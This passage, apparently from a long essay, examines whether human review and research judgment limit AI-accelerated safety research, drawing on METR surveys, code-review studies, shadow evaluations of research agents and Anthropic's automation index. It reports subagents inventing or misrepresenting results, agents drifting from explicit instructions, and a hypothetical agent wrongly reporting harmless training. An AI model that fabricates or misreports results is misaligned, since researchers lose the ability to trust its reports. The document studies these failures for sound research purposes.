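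Readers have good reason to distrust the exact multiples. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR paid roughly 70% of participants. METR staff looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The staff could see public output from two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about its 2025 experiment. Developers in that experiment overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

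Scientists outside AI report more directly how much time they spend checking. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States or the United Kingdom for *AI in Science*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saves them nearly 7 hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI output, a figure that Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) cite in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

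Of the scientists who save time, 54% spend a quarter of the saving or less on checking. For someone who saves 7 hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes, so checking can take real time but still leaves these scientists most of the time they saved. The percentage leaves out anyone who saves no time at all, and that group could include people who lose the whole saving to checking. It also doesn't show whether those who spent little time checking had reliable results or simply trusted them.

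Nearly half of the scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, separate from any backlog of unread reports, according to Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Many of these scientists need a laboratory to test a hypothesis, and Hall, drawing on the report's findings, writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less there. A safety researcher who tests language models can clear the same kind of backlog without a laboratory by launching more runs, which shifts the wait towards the processors or the person who reads the output.

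An OpenAI survey further from safety research also found that checking takes time. About 45% of the 251 scientists surveyed said that the time they had to spend checking or correcting the model's answers limited its usefulness, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, which relays a report in Nature. Respondents still estimated that they completed research tasks nearly twice as fast with the model. The study had not gone through peer review.

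The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 office workers and other "digital workers", who saved roughly 11 hours a week with AI but spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already account for this, the net saving is less than five. Glean, which sells workplace AI, sponsored the survey, and the six hours include rerunning prompts, which is not the same as verifying results. But 41% of the workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked, so they may well spend less time checking than the work needs.

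### Measured from logs: seven people at METR

Logs avoid the problem of faulty memory. In another study, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person actually spent and found that time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13.

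METR treats the results as a soft upper bound on the real gain. It checked the model's estimates against only 34 human ones, and the model usually predicted a longer time than the human had. People also choose tasks that suit the agent. One staff member said that 3.5 of 8 sampled code changes would not have happened without AI, and these made up about 47% of the sample's estimated working time. Someone who codes with an agent for four hours at a fourfold saving and then spends four hours in meetings gains a factor of only 2.5 over the day.

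METR's method of measuring human time matters most when estimating how long people spend checking results. METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. One short message therefore counts as ten minutes, while half an hour of reading between messages may not count at all. The method also misses the time a researcher spends going through results on paper after closing the session.

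In the most extreme transcript, a staff member typed only two messages to have an agent compare 23 software tools against a specification. The model estimated that the job would have taken 785 minutes by hand, and METR calculated a 196-fold time saving, which implies about four minutes of human time. That is enough time to request the comparison but not to check 23 assessments. It is impossible to tell from the log whether anyone checked them, so the calculation may leave out time spent on checking.

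METR recognised that agents create a new need for people to understand what the agents have made. It told the model to leave out requests to explain code from the same session, because engineers who had written the code themselves would not need an explanation. The time people spend asking for and reading these explanations still counts, at least in part, on the other side of the ratio. Sorting the typed messages in the same transcripts into new instructions, questions about results and corrections could give a better picture of where researchers' time goes.

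The person with the largest time saving, about 12 times, ran more than two main agents at once on average and was active in Claude Code for about 11 hours a day. The person with the smallest, about 2 times, nearly always ran one agent at a time and was active for little more than an hour a day. METR can't tell from seven people whether running more agents caused the larger saving, or whether the extra work was worth as much.

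### Individual accounts

The METR staff member with the largest time saving says he puts effort into detailed plans and verification instructions before the agents start. The agents can then sometimes work alone for one to three hours or more while he opens other sessions. This moves some of his work from checking at the end to planning at the start. His account doesn't fit neatly with the idea that researchers fall further behind with every finished run, but it doesn't show how carefully he reads the agents' output.

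Cunningham concluded from METR's exercise that human feedback would limit him, and Rush's second day went the same way. Both were describing agents that did not yet exist, whereas the employees Anthropic quotes were describing their actual work. One says that people have the ideas and models can implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Another says that on good days everything seems automated, but on bad days everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". This employee loses understanding of the work, which may go unnoticed until something fails. The employees are anonymous and may not work on safety, and Anthropic selected the quotations.

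People who deliberately let agents produce as much as possible report the clearest review backlog. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic in optimisation or physical science, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they say they lack the time, and for some results perhaps the ability, to decide which results to trust. Their setup was almost guaranteed to produce a backlog because they told the agents not to stop. A team that starts an experiment only when it has a question to answer would have a smaller backlog.

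Backlogs can also form within a single working session. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams that worked under time pressure with AI assistants. A member of one team reported mid-session, "No time to consume AI generated results and make knowledgeable decisions on it." When describing what had gone wrong, two teams independently said they "plowed ahead instead of vetting". They also lost time copying text between their private assistants and the shared project, which better software could fix without more reviewers. The teams kept incomplete records of what they did with each output, so the complaints are better evidence of how people felt than of how much they left unchecked.

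The bottleneck for safety researchers probably depends on the kind of experiment. With a toy model, a run may finish within an hour and produce a score that a program can compute, so an agent can try many variants and the researcher soon has many results to read. With a full-sized model, runs take longer and the measures are less clear, so the researcher may spend more of the day deciding which variant is worth running, or waiting for it to finish, and have few results to check. A researcher could move from one situation to the other within a single project.

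### The missing hours of senior reviewers

None of these studies reports how much time reviewing takes for senior staff at safety organisations, or for the mentors who supervise newcomers' research in fellowship programmes. Those hours matter most for the argument, because a team often can't replace an experienced reviewer by hiring someone else. Kwa's timetable allows two days for provisional approval by METR's leadership and eight for internal review, but these are imagined waiting times rather than hours spent reading.

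METR may already have data that partly answers this question. It asked survey participants how they divide their working time between activities and how they review AI's work, but lacked the capacity to analyse those answers for its published report.

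## What happened to code review when agents began writing most of the code?

Software companies have already had to review far more work than before, and they keep much better records of it than research teams do. Colleagues can read, comment on and approve a pull request before someone merges it, and the hosting platform logs the time of each step. The platform also logs a revert if someone undoes a merged change because it caused trouble.

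### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

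The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. It is harder to say how much of the increase in output AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their earlier output and with their coworkers' output in the same month, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Other methods give smaller figures, and developers chose when to start using AI. But this uncertainty matters little for review, because somebody had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever caused them.

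The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

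The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This resembles the earlier example of the reviewer who clears 8 results a week however many the agents deliver. But three commented reviews a month can't fill anyone's working hours, so reviewers were probably limited by how much time they were willing or allowed to spend. Reviewers may also approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, so comments are an imperfect sign of attention.

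Review also became slower for a time. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time was probably not due to rework. Across the company, nine in ten merged pull requests were finished within about 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and the wait then fell. For pull requests with a commented human review, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall wait fell because more changes bypassed this kind of review, not because people reviewed faster, so the fall doesn't mean that the bottleneck had gone.

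### Did thinner review let more faults through?

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They call the share of pull requests that merged essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%, and reverts became a slightly smaller share of the total. After an AI-authored change merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more activity in general.

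The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a lenient reviewer also merges bad code. The revert rate is better evidence, but it counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, and many harmless changes can lower it. Neither measure covers security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The figures therefore make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely but don't rule out a slow decline. They also fit a more reassuring explanation, that much of the human review that disappeared had never caught many faults.

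### Reviewers at other companies and in open source

One company that pays for unlimited AI tools may not be typical. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. The survey respondents typically spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Of those who compared their reviewing with how it was before AI-assisted coding, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said AI made this shift possible by clearing up small defects, but also that the volume of code forced them to make it.

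Developers who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty keeping up. AI review may still help, since the most overloaded developers may have been the first to try it. Developers rated other measures as most helpful, including more organisational support for review and making authors do more of the checking before they submit.

Reviewers also check AI-written code differently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 239 people ranked eight review activities by how much time they take, with 1 being the most. Running the code or trying it out ranked higher for AI-written changes (4.91 on average) than for human-written ones (5.98). This makes sense if AI-written code tends to look right even when it's wrong.

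Many AI-assisted changes to open-source projects get no outside review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. They also closed faster than other pull requests, whereas AI-authored changes at He and colleagues' company closed more slowly. The lack of review could help explain the difference, because an unreviewed change doesn't wait for a reviewer. Where people do review, poor submissions add to their work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9% of surveyed reviewers called low-effort, AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a major problem.

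The open-source evidence closest to AI research comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which covers AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of its starting level for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for comparable pull requests without it.

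Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. If people had written as many comments as before, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of what it was. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers may have spread about the same amount of work over far more code, as the median reviewer in He and colleagues' study did.

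### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, to the point where users can install it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting platform GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

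Their explanation is that each stage needs both the output of the stage before it and some human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by the factor

growth = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If the earlier stage's output rises by 1%, the next stage's output rises by about θ%. σ measures how easily extra output can replace human effort. Under Amdahl's law, no such replacement is possible. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25 (so ρ is −3), which means that replacement is difficult.

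To see what this implies, suppose θ is 0.5. If agents multiply the earlier output by 2.8, the next stage grows by a factor of 1.24. If they multiply it without limit, the factor is still only 1.26. In this example, almost all of the possible benefit has arrived before the earlier output triples, and further gains have to come from the human effort. The formula holds that effort fixed, but a team could move people to the later stages, as Demirer advises in an interview with Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

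The study is good evidence that when code becomes easier to write, the output of finished software grows less than the output of code. It is weaker evidence that review is the reason. Demirer and colleagues did not measure how long reviewers took. They inferred a human bottleneck from where the gains shrank, but the work between a pull request and a release also includes testing and deciding what is worth shipping. The 30% figure contains no contribution from agents that work alone, because those agents can't publish a release. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall but their total use didn't, so people may not have wanted some of the extra software.

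### What the AI companies report

Figures from AI companies are closer to AI research but less detailed. At Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. It calls human code review a bottleneck but gives no figures for waiting times, reviewer hours or the share of changes that people still read.

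Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old code changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. All of these bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so the result suggests that an AI reviewer can add to those checks. It doesn't show that the AI could replace human reviewers, because the estimate doesn't cover the bugs that people did catch. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewer raised false alarms, which take time to deal with.

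Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three language models to estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, and they don't show how much of the code anyone read. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

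### METR's trial and why its sequel failed

For a while, the best-known result on AI and programming was that AI made people slower. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long the task took, including any time spent prompting the AI or repairing its output. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

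That result describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published an update in February 2026. With AI, tasks now took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

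METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put off other developers. Those who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

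Even a perfect version of this trial would not settle the question about review, because it timed only the developer who did the task. At He and colleagues' company, the main burden was on the coworkers who had to approve the result.

### Where the comparison with research fails

Code that does the wrong thing often causes a visible failure, such as a failed test, a page that won't load, or a customer complaint. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. People can see the drop in errors without reading every fix, although they might still need to read the fixes to find side effects.

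A mistaken research finding may never break anything. In the bad-advice experiment, suppose the agent's script questions the original model instead of the fine-tuned one. The script runs without an error, the misbehaviour rate comes out low, and the agent reports that the training was harmless. No user would notice the mistake, and if the team then drops the subject, nobody runs the later experiment that would have exposed it. A software test could confirm that the script loaded the right model, but no software test can show that two dozen questions fairly sample a model's behaviour.

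He and colleagues' results may be less reassuring for a research team. After their company cut back on human review, it could watch its reverts and bug fixes for signs of trouble. A research team could count its withdrawn findings, but people usually withdraw a finding only after someone rechecks it. If the team checks less, that count may well fall even as the number of wrong findings rises.

Some software has the same problem. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in the code used to develop an AI model can carry over into the trained model, where it may be undetectable, and that fixing it requires retraining the model. Much of the code at an AI company is used to develop models, so incidents on a public website are a poor measure of how many such flaws get past review.

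Research code is easier to review than product code in one respect. Other engineers build on product code for years, so its reviewers also care about structure and style. When a script produces one chart and is never used again, the reviewer can ignore both and spend the time checking that the chart is right.

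## How good are agents at deciding what to investigate?

A reviewer who confirms that a chart is correct still has to judge whether anyone needed it. Researchers often treat this kind of judgment as a single talent, which makes it hard to say whether agents have it. It is easier to test as a set of separate decisions, and the bad-advice experiment involves at least five.

| Decision | In the bad-advice experiment | A way to test an agent |
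|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Is it worth knowing whether bad financial advice spoils a model, or is another question more useful? | Experts rank its questions alongside researchers' questions without knowing who wrote which |
| Choosing the evidence | Which comparison models and test questions would settle it? | Experts judge whether the planned experiment could settle the question |
| Picking the next step | The misbehaviour rate comes out low. Should the team check the script, add test questions or train for longer? | Compare its suggestion with what a researcher did and how that turned out |
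| Abandoning a dead end | How many failed runs justify giving up on an idea? | Record what it drops, when, and on what evidence |
| Knowing when a result is good enough | Is the finding ready to publish? | Compare its verdict on its own work with an expert's |

Two studies from 2026 cover the last four decisions between them. In both, people had already chosen the question.

### Two unpublished papers

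In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent and asked the papers' authors to grade the result as a conference submission. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

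One question came from safety researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning a model to be more cheerful changes its weights, and the difference between the new and old weights can serve as a "direction" for cheerfulness. The agent had to find out whether people can use such directions to measure and control a model's personality, whether they are independent of each other, and whether they affect behaviour that nobody trained for. This matters for safety because a model's personality can influence, for example, how readily it games a metric.

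The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it received. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The detector also had to use a distinctive feature of this type of model.

Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for rented processors, and access to the open web. They could delegate work to subagents and check how much time and money they had left. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought would be enough. People intervened three times. They patched a software bug, added the sixth day when the drafts fell short of the agents' own standard, and asked for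 a rewrite because the drafts were unreadable.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing directory. When a test on a second model seemed to overturn its main finding, the same agent checked the statistics and found an error. Most of the coauthors who made predictions expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither did.

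The authors nonetheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 ("strong reject"). David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, so the problems arose after the agents had chosen their hypotheses.

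In the personality paper's most interesting result, the agent trained a model on the style of misaligned answers, and the model adopted the style without becoming broadly harmful. Africa found this significant because it went against what he expected from emergent misalignment. But emergent misalignment is hard to produce, and he suspected that it didn't appear largely because the agent's datasets were small and hand-made. The agent chose a question worth testing, but if he is right, its datasets couldn't answer it.

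### The early retreat from ambitious ideas

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. It stopped after five hours because the first method gave some positive results, and it never tried the other two. It had also planned to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but dropped this claim when an early test found no evidence for it.

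The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. But he objected to concluding from a few failures that no detector could work, which he called "proof by example".

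In these retreats, the agents typically tested their boldest hypothesis first, on small or artificial datasets, and took a negative result as a refutation. But such tests are often underpowered, meaning too small to detect a real effect reliably, so a negative result is weak evidence against the hypothesis. An agent that works this way will discard its best ideas first and end up with a claim too modest for its tests to refute.

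In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early. To prevent this, they barred the agents from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but the agents still committed too early.

### The five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures from the logs. The first is poor judgment about what makes research publishable. The agents presented thin negative results as substantial findings and relied on hand-picked examples.

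The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents answered by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. An experienced researcher might have redesigned the experiment or found a stronger test of the same hypothesis.

The third failure was ineffective backtracking. Although the agents dropped hypotheses quickly, they were slow to drop a project. They reran experiments and repaired details, but neither agent went back to the beginning after committing to a direction, even though it could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts.

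The agents also showed poor awareness of their resources. The personality agent used just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about two fifths. One of them declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent can read and revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents trained on human writing underestimate how much they can do in that time.

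The last failure is instruction drift, in which the agents gradually stopped following explicit rules. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. This is mostly a problem of memory over a long run, and better software could plausibly fix it without improving the agents' judgment.

Kirgis and colleagues found no cheating by the agents. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft. In the rejected papers, the agents were honest about the limitations of their work, sometimes excessively so.

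### A second model and the limits of the study

Poor software can make a capable model look incapable, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent software built for it. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money moving from one hypothesis to the next, and began to scale up a candidate only when little was left. Like the first agent, which had held back its budget, it ended with underpowered experiments and no new contribution. It did choose better evidence in one respect, because it found and used a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or place, whereas the first agent had mostly created artificial shifts.

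Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way and were coauthors of the study that reported the results. In a note he would not have put in a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. A reviewer who had never seen his paper could not have counted that against the agent. Some members of the core team also openly acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

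These biases could have lowered the agents' scores by about a point. They are unlikely to have made good papers look bad, because anyone can see several of the faults, such as five personality traits chosen by hand or a general conclusion drawn from a handful of failed signals.

The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. Nobody gave a researcher the same questions and six days, and many good researchers would probably fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in that time, so the scores don't show that agents have worse judgment than people. The logs are better evidence about the agents' judgment, since they show agents settling for weak claims while they still had time and money to test stronger ones. The experiment's design may have contributed to this, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. That requirement may have pushed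 the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

Opus 4.8 was also not Anthropic's strongest model. The company limits what its stronger Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test that model at full strength. They plan further runs with Fable 5, Opus 5 and a larger set of papers.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic tested a much smaller decision, what to do next in an investigation, and its models did far better. Claude models proposed a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and a Claude judge compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The sessions were from January to March 2026 and covered investigations such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. The models saw only the work up to the detour, while the judge also saw how the session ended.

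Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, chance could shift either figure by about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The comparison covers only moments when researchers took a detour, so it doesn't show that agents have better judgment overall. An ordinary chess player would often suggest a better move than a grandmaster if shown only the grandmaster's blunders. Anthropic itself says that the comparison is not like-for-like.

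It also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. There Anthropic found that the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A rough calculation shows what the two results imply together. If a fraction d of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, the model wins this share of them:

model's share = 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

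If one decision in five is a detour, the model wins about 29% of the time. It would win half the time only if about 68% of researchers' decisions were detours. The real figure could differ because many decisions are neither detours nor especially strong, and the 20% may not describe Mythos Preview exactly. Still, the model would be the better guide overall only if researchers were wrong most of the time.

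Hindsight makes both results more extreme, because the judge had information about how the researcher's step turned out, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. This biases the judge against the researcher at detours, where any untried alternative looks attractive beside a known failure, and towards the researcher at strong moments. The strong moments do at least show that the judge, itself a Claude model, didn't simply favour Claude's suggestions, since it wouldn't then have preferred the researcher's step so often.

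Comparisons between models are fairer because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. The test is therefore good evidence that models are getting better at suggesting next steps, but weak evidence that they are now better at it than people.

The two figures suggest that researchers should use the model for a second opinion. Its suggestion is often better than the researcher's own when the researcher has gone wrong, but usually worse otherwise. Researchers don't know mid-session which case applies, so choosing between the two suggestions also takes judgment.

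### How much research Claude "leads"

The claim that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 Anthropic post that introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would also identify the problem and decide what work it required. Anthropic estimated from internal records, including Slack messages, that the share of work at AL4 had risen from under 1% in February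 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no area the company measured had reached AL5.

By this definition, Claude can lead a task that a person chose, so the share could rise to 100% without an agent ever choosing a research question. The share also measures how little direction an agent needs, not how good its research is. The agents in the shadow evaluations worked from a single question and did nearly everything themselves, so their two projects would arguably count as AI-led, but the graders rejected both.

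Anthropic also rated itself, using its own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The increase from 1% to 26% is large enough that agents very likely need less direction than they did in February, but the exact share depends on how a model interprets workplace records.

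Some outsiders have seen better evidence, but the public hasn't. Evaluators saw confidential company material for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other AI developers. Even people who had read that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had warned in January 2026 that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

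### Will judgment stay scarce?

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be just another capability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny or solving linguistic riddles, which earlier models did badly. It also reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

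That rise is impressive, but a task can count as "open-ended" here even if the answer is recognisable once found. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. The engineer didn't know the answer in advance but could recognise it because the crashes stopped. When an agent picks the right research direction, there is no comparable sign that it has done so.

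The opposing argument is that people learn judgment slowly, from feedback that is rare and late, and that AI systems will have the same difficulty. An agent that writes code can learn within minutes whether a test passes. Chen and colleagues' system uses half-hour training runs, so it can make up to 96 scored attempts in 48 hours. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, a six-day project received one human verdict, and Kirgis and colleagues say that such grading takes an expert days. At two working days per paper, grading 1,000 papers would take one expert about eight years. Even an expert's verdict may prove wrong once other people try to build on the work.

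Anthropic says that more computing power and data might not give AI the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that developing this judgment might require a new kind of AI architecture. The company thinks this is unlikely because no capability it can measure has stopped improving yet.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because feedback is much rarer for some decisions than for others. A single research session contains many next steps, and its outcome gives some indication of which ones were good. Anthropic's test turned old sessions into hundreds of comparisons, and a company could use a similar method to train a model. It is therefore reasonable to expect agents to get better quickly at choosing next steps, and they have. Decisions to restart a project or call it finished come up much less often. The agents in the shadow evaluations handled these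 decisions badly, though they were quite good at small corrections.

This pattern supports the view that agents won't gain judgment all at once, but it doesn't show that they will never gain the slower parts. Each shadow evaluation covers one model, so only repeated evaluations with newer models can show how quickly the failures disappear. The pilot runs provide a little evidence. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 read the literature poorly and wrote much worse. Extended reasoning improved both, but the five failure modes remained.

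Kirgis and colleagues disagree about why the agents failed, and the cause also matters for the forecast. Some of them blame a lack of creativity, while others blame epistemic lock-in, in which an agent sticks to its early conclusions. Lock-in might have a simple fix that doesn't require the model to have better research taste, such as giving the question to a fresh agent every day. But a stronger model won't necessarily find that fix. When the team asked Fable 5 to improve the agents' software based on the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes in response to a single run, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.

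Another argument against a lasting scarcity of judgment is that teams need less of it when agents can run experiments easily. Anthropic points out that most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Similarly, a safety team could have agents try every experiment idea its members have ever written down and keep the ones that work.

Trying many ideas helps only if a test can tell which ones work. Suppose a team has 20 ideas, of which 2 are good. Its quick test detects a good idea 30% of the time and wrongly approves a bad one 5% of the time. The chance of missing both good ideas is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. On average, the team will approve 0.6 good ideas and 0.9 bad ones, so most of its apparent discoveries will be false. If a larger experiment detects good ideas 90% of the time, the chance of missing both falls to 1%. Agents help greatly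 here if they make the larger experiment easy to run, but someone first has to recognise that the quick test is too weak.

The agents in the shadow evaluations had plenty of ideas and money to spare, but used neither to build a better test. Agents do much better on alignment problems that come with a reliable score, as in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, where people supplied the test in advance. When runs are cheap, agents can try many ideas, so guessing which will succeed matters less. But a poorly chosen test makes the results unreliable for every idea evaluated with it.

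Anthropic also claims, more cautiously, that even if Claude never develops good research taste, people can focus on setting directions while agents handle the rest, so each researcher will steer far more work than before. Research would be faster, but good judgment would be just as scarce. A researcher who picks a misguided question today wastes perhaps a month of their own time. With fifty agents working on it, the same mistake can also produce fifty reports that somebody has to read.

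## What errors can a convincing write-up hide?

A reviewer can check an agent's report by reading the text, the code or the logs, which record each command and its output, or by running new tests. Only some errors are visible in the text, so the kind of error determines which of these checks will find it and how much work that takes.

Suppose the agent in the running example has trained its model on bad financial advice and returned a clear, well-organised report. Any of six errors could have produced the report's conclusion.

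### Training that never took effect

A mistake in the training script kept the model's weights from changing, so the agent compared the original model with itself. It found no increase in harmful answers and concluded in its report that the training was harmless.

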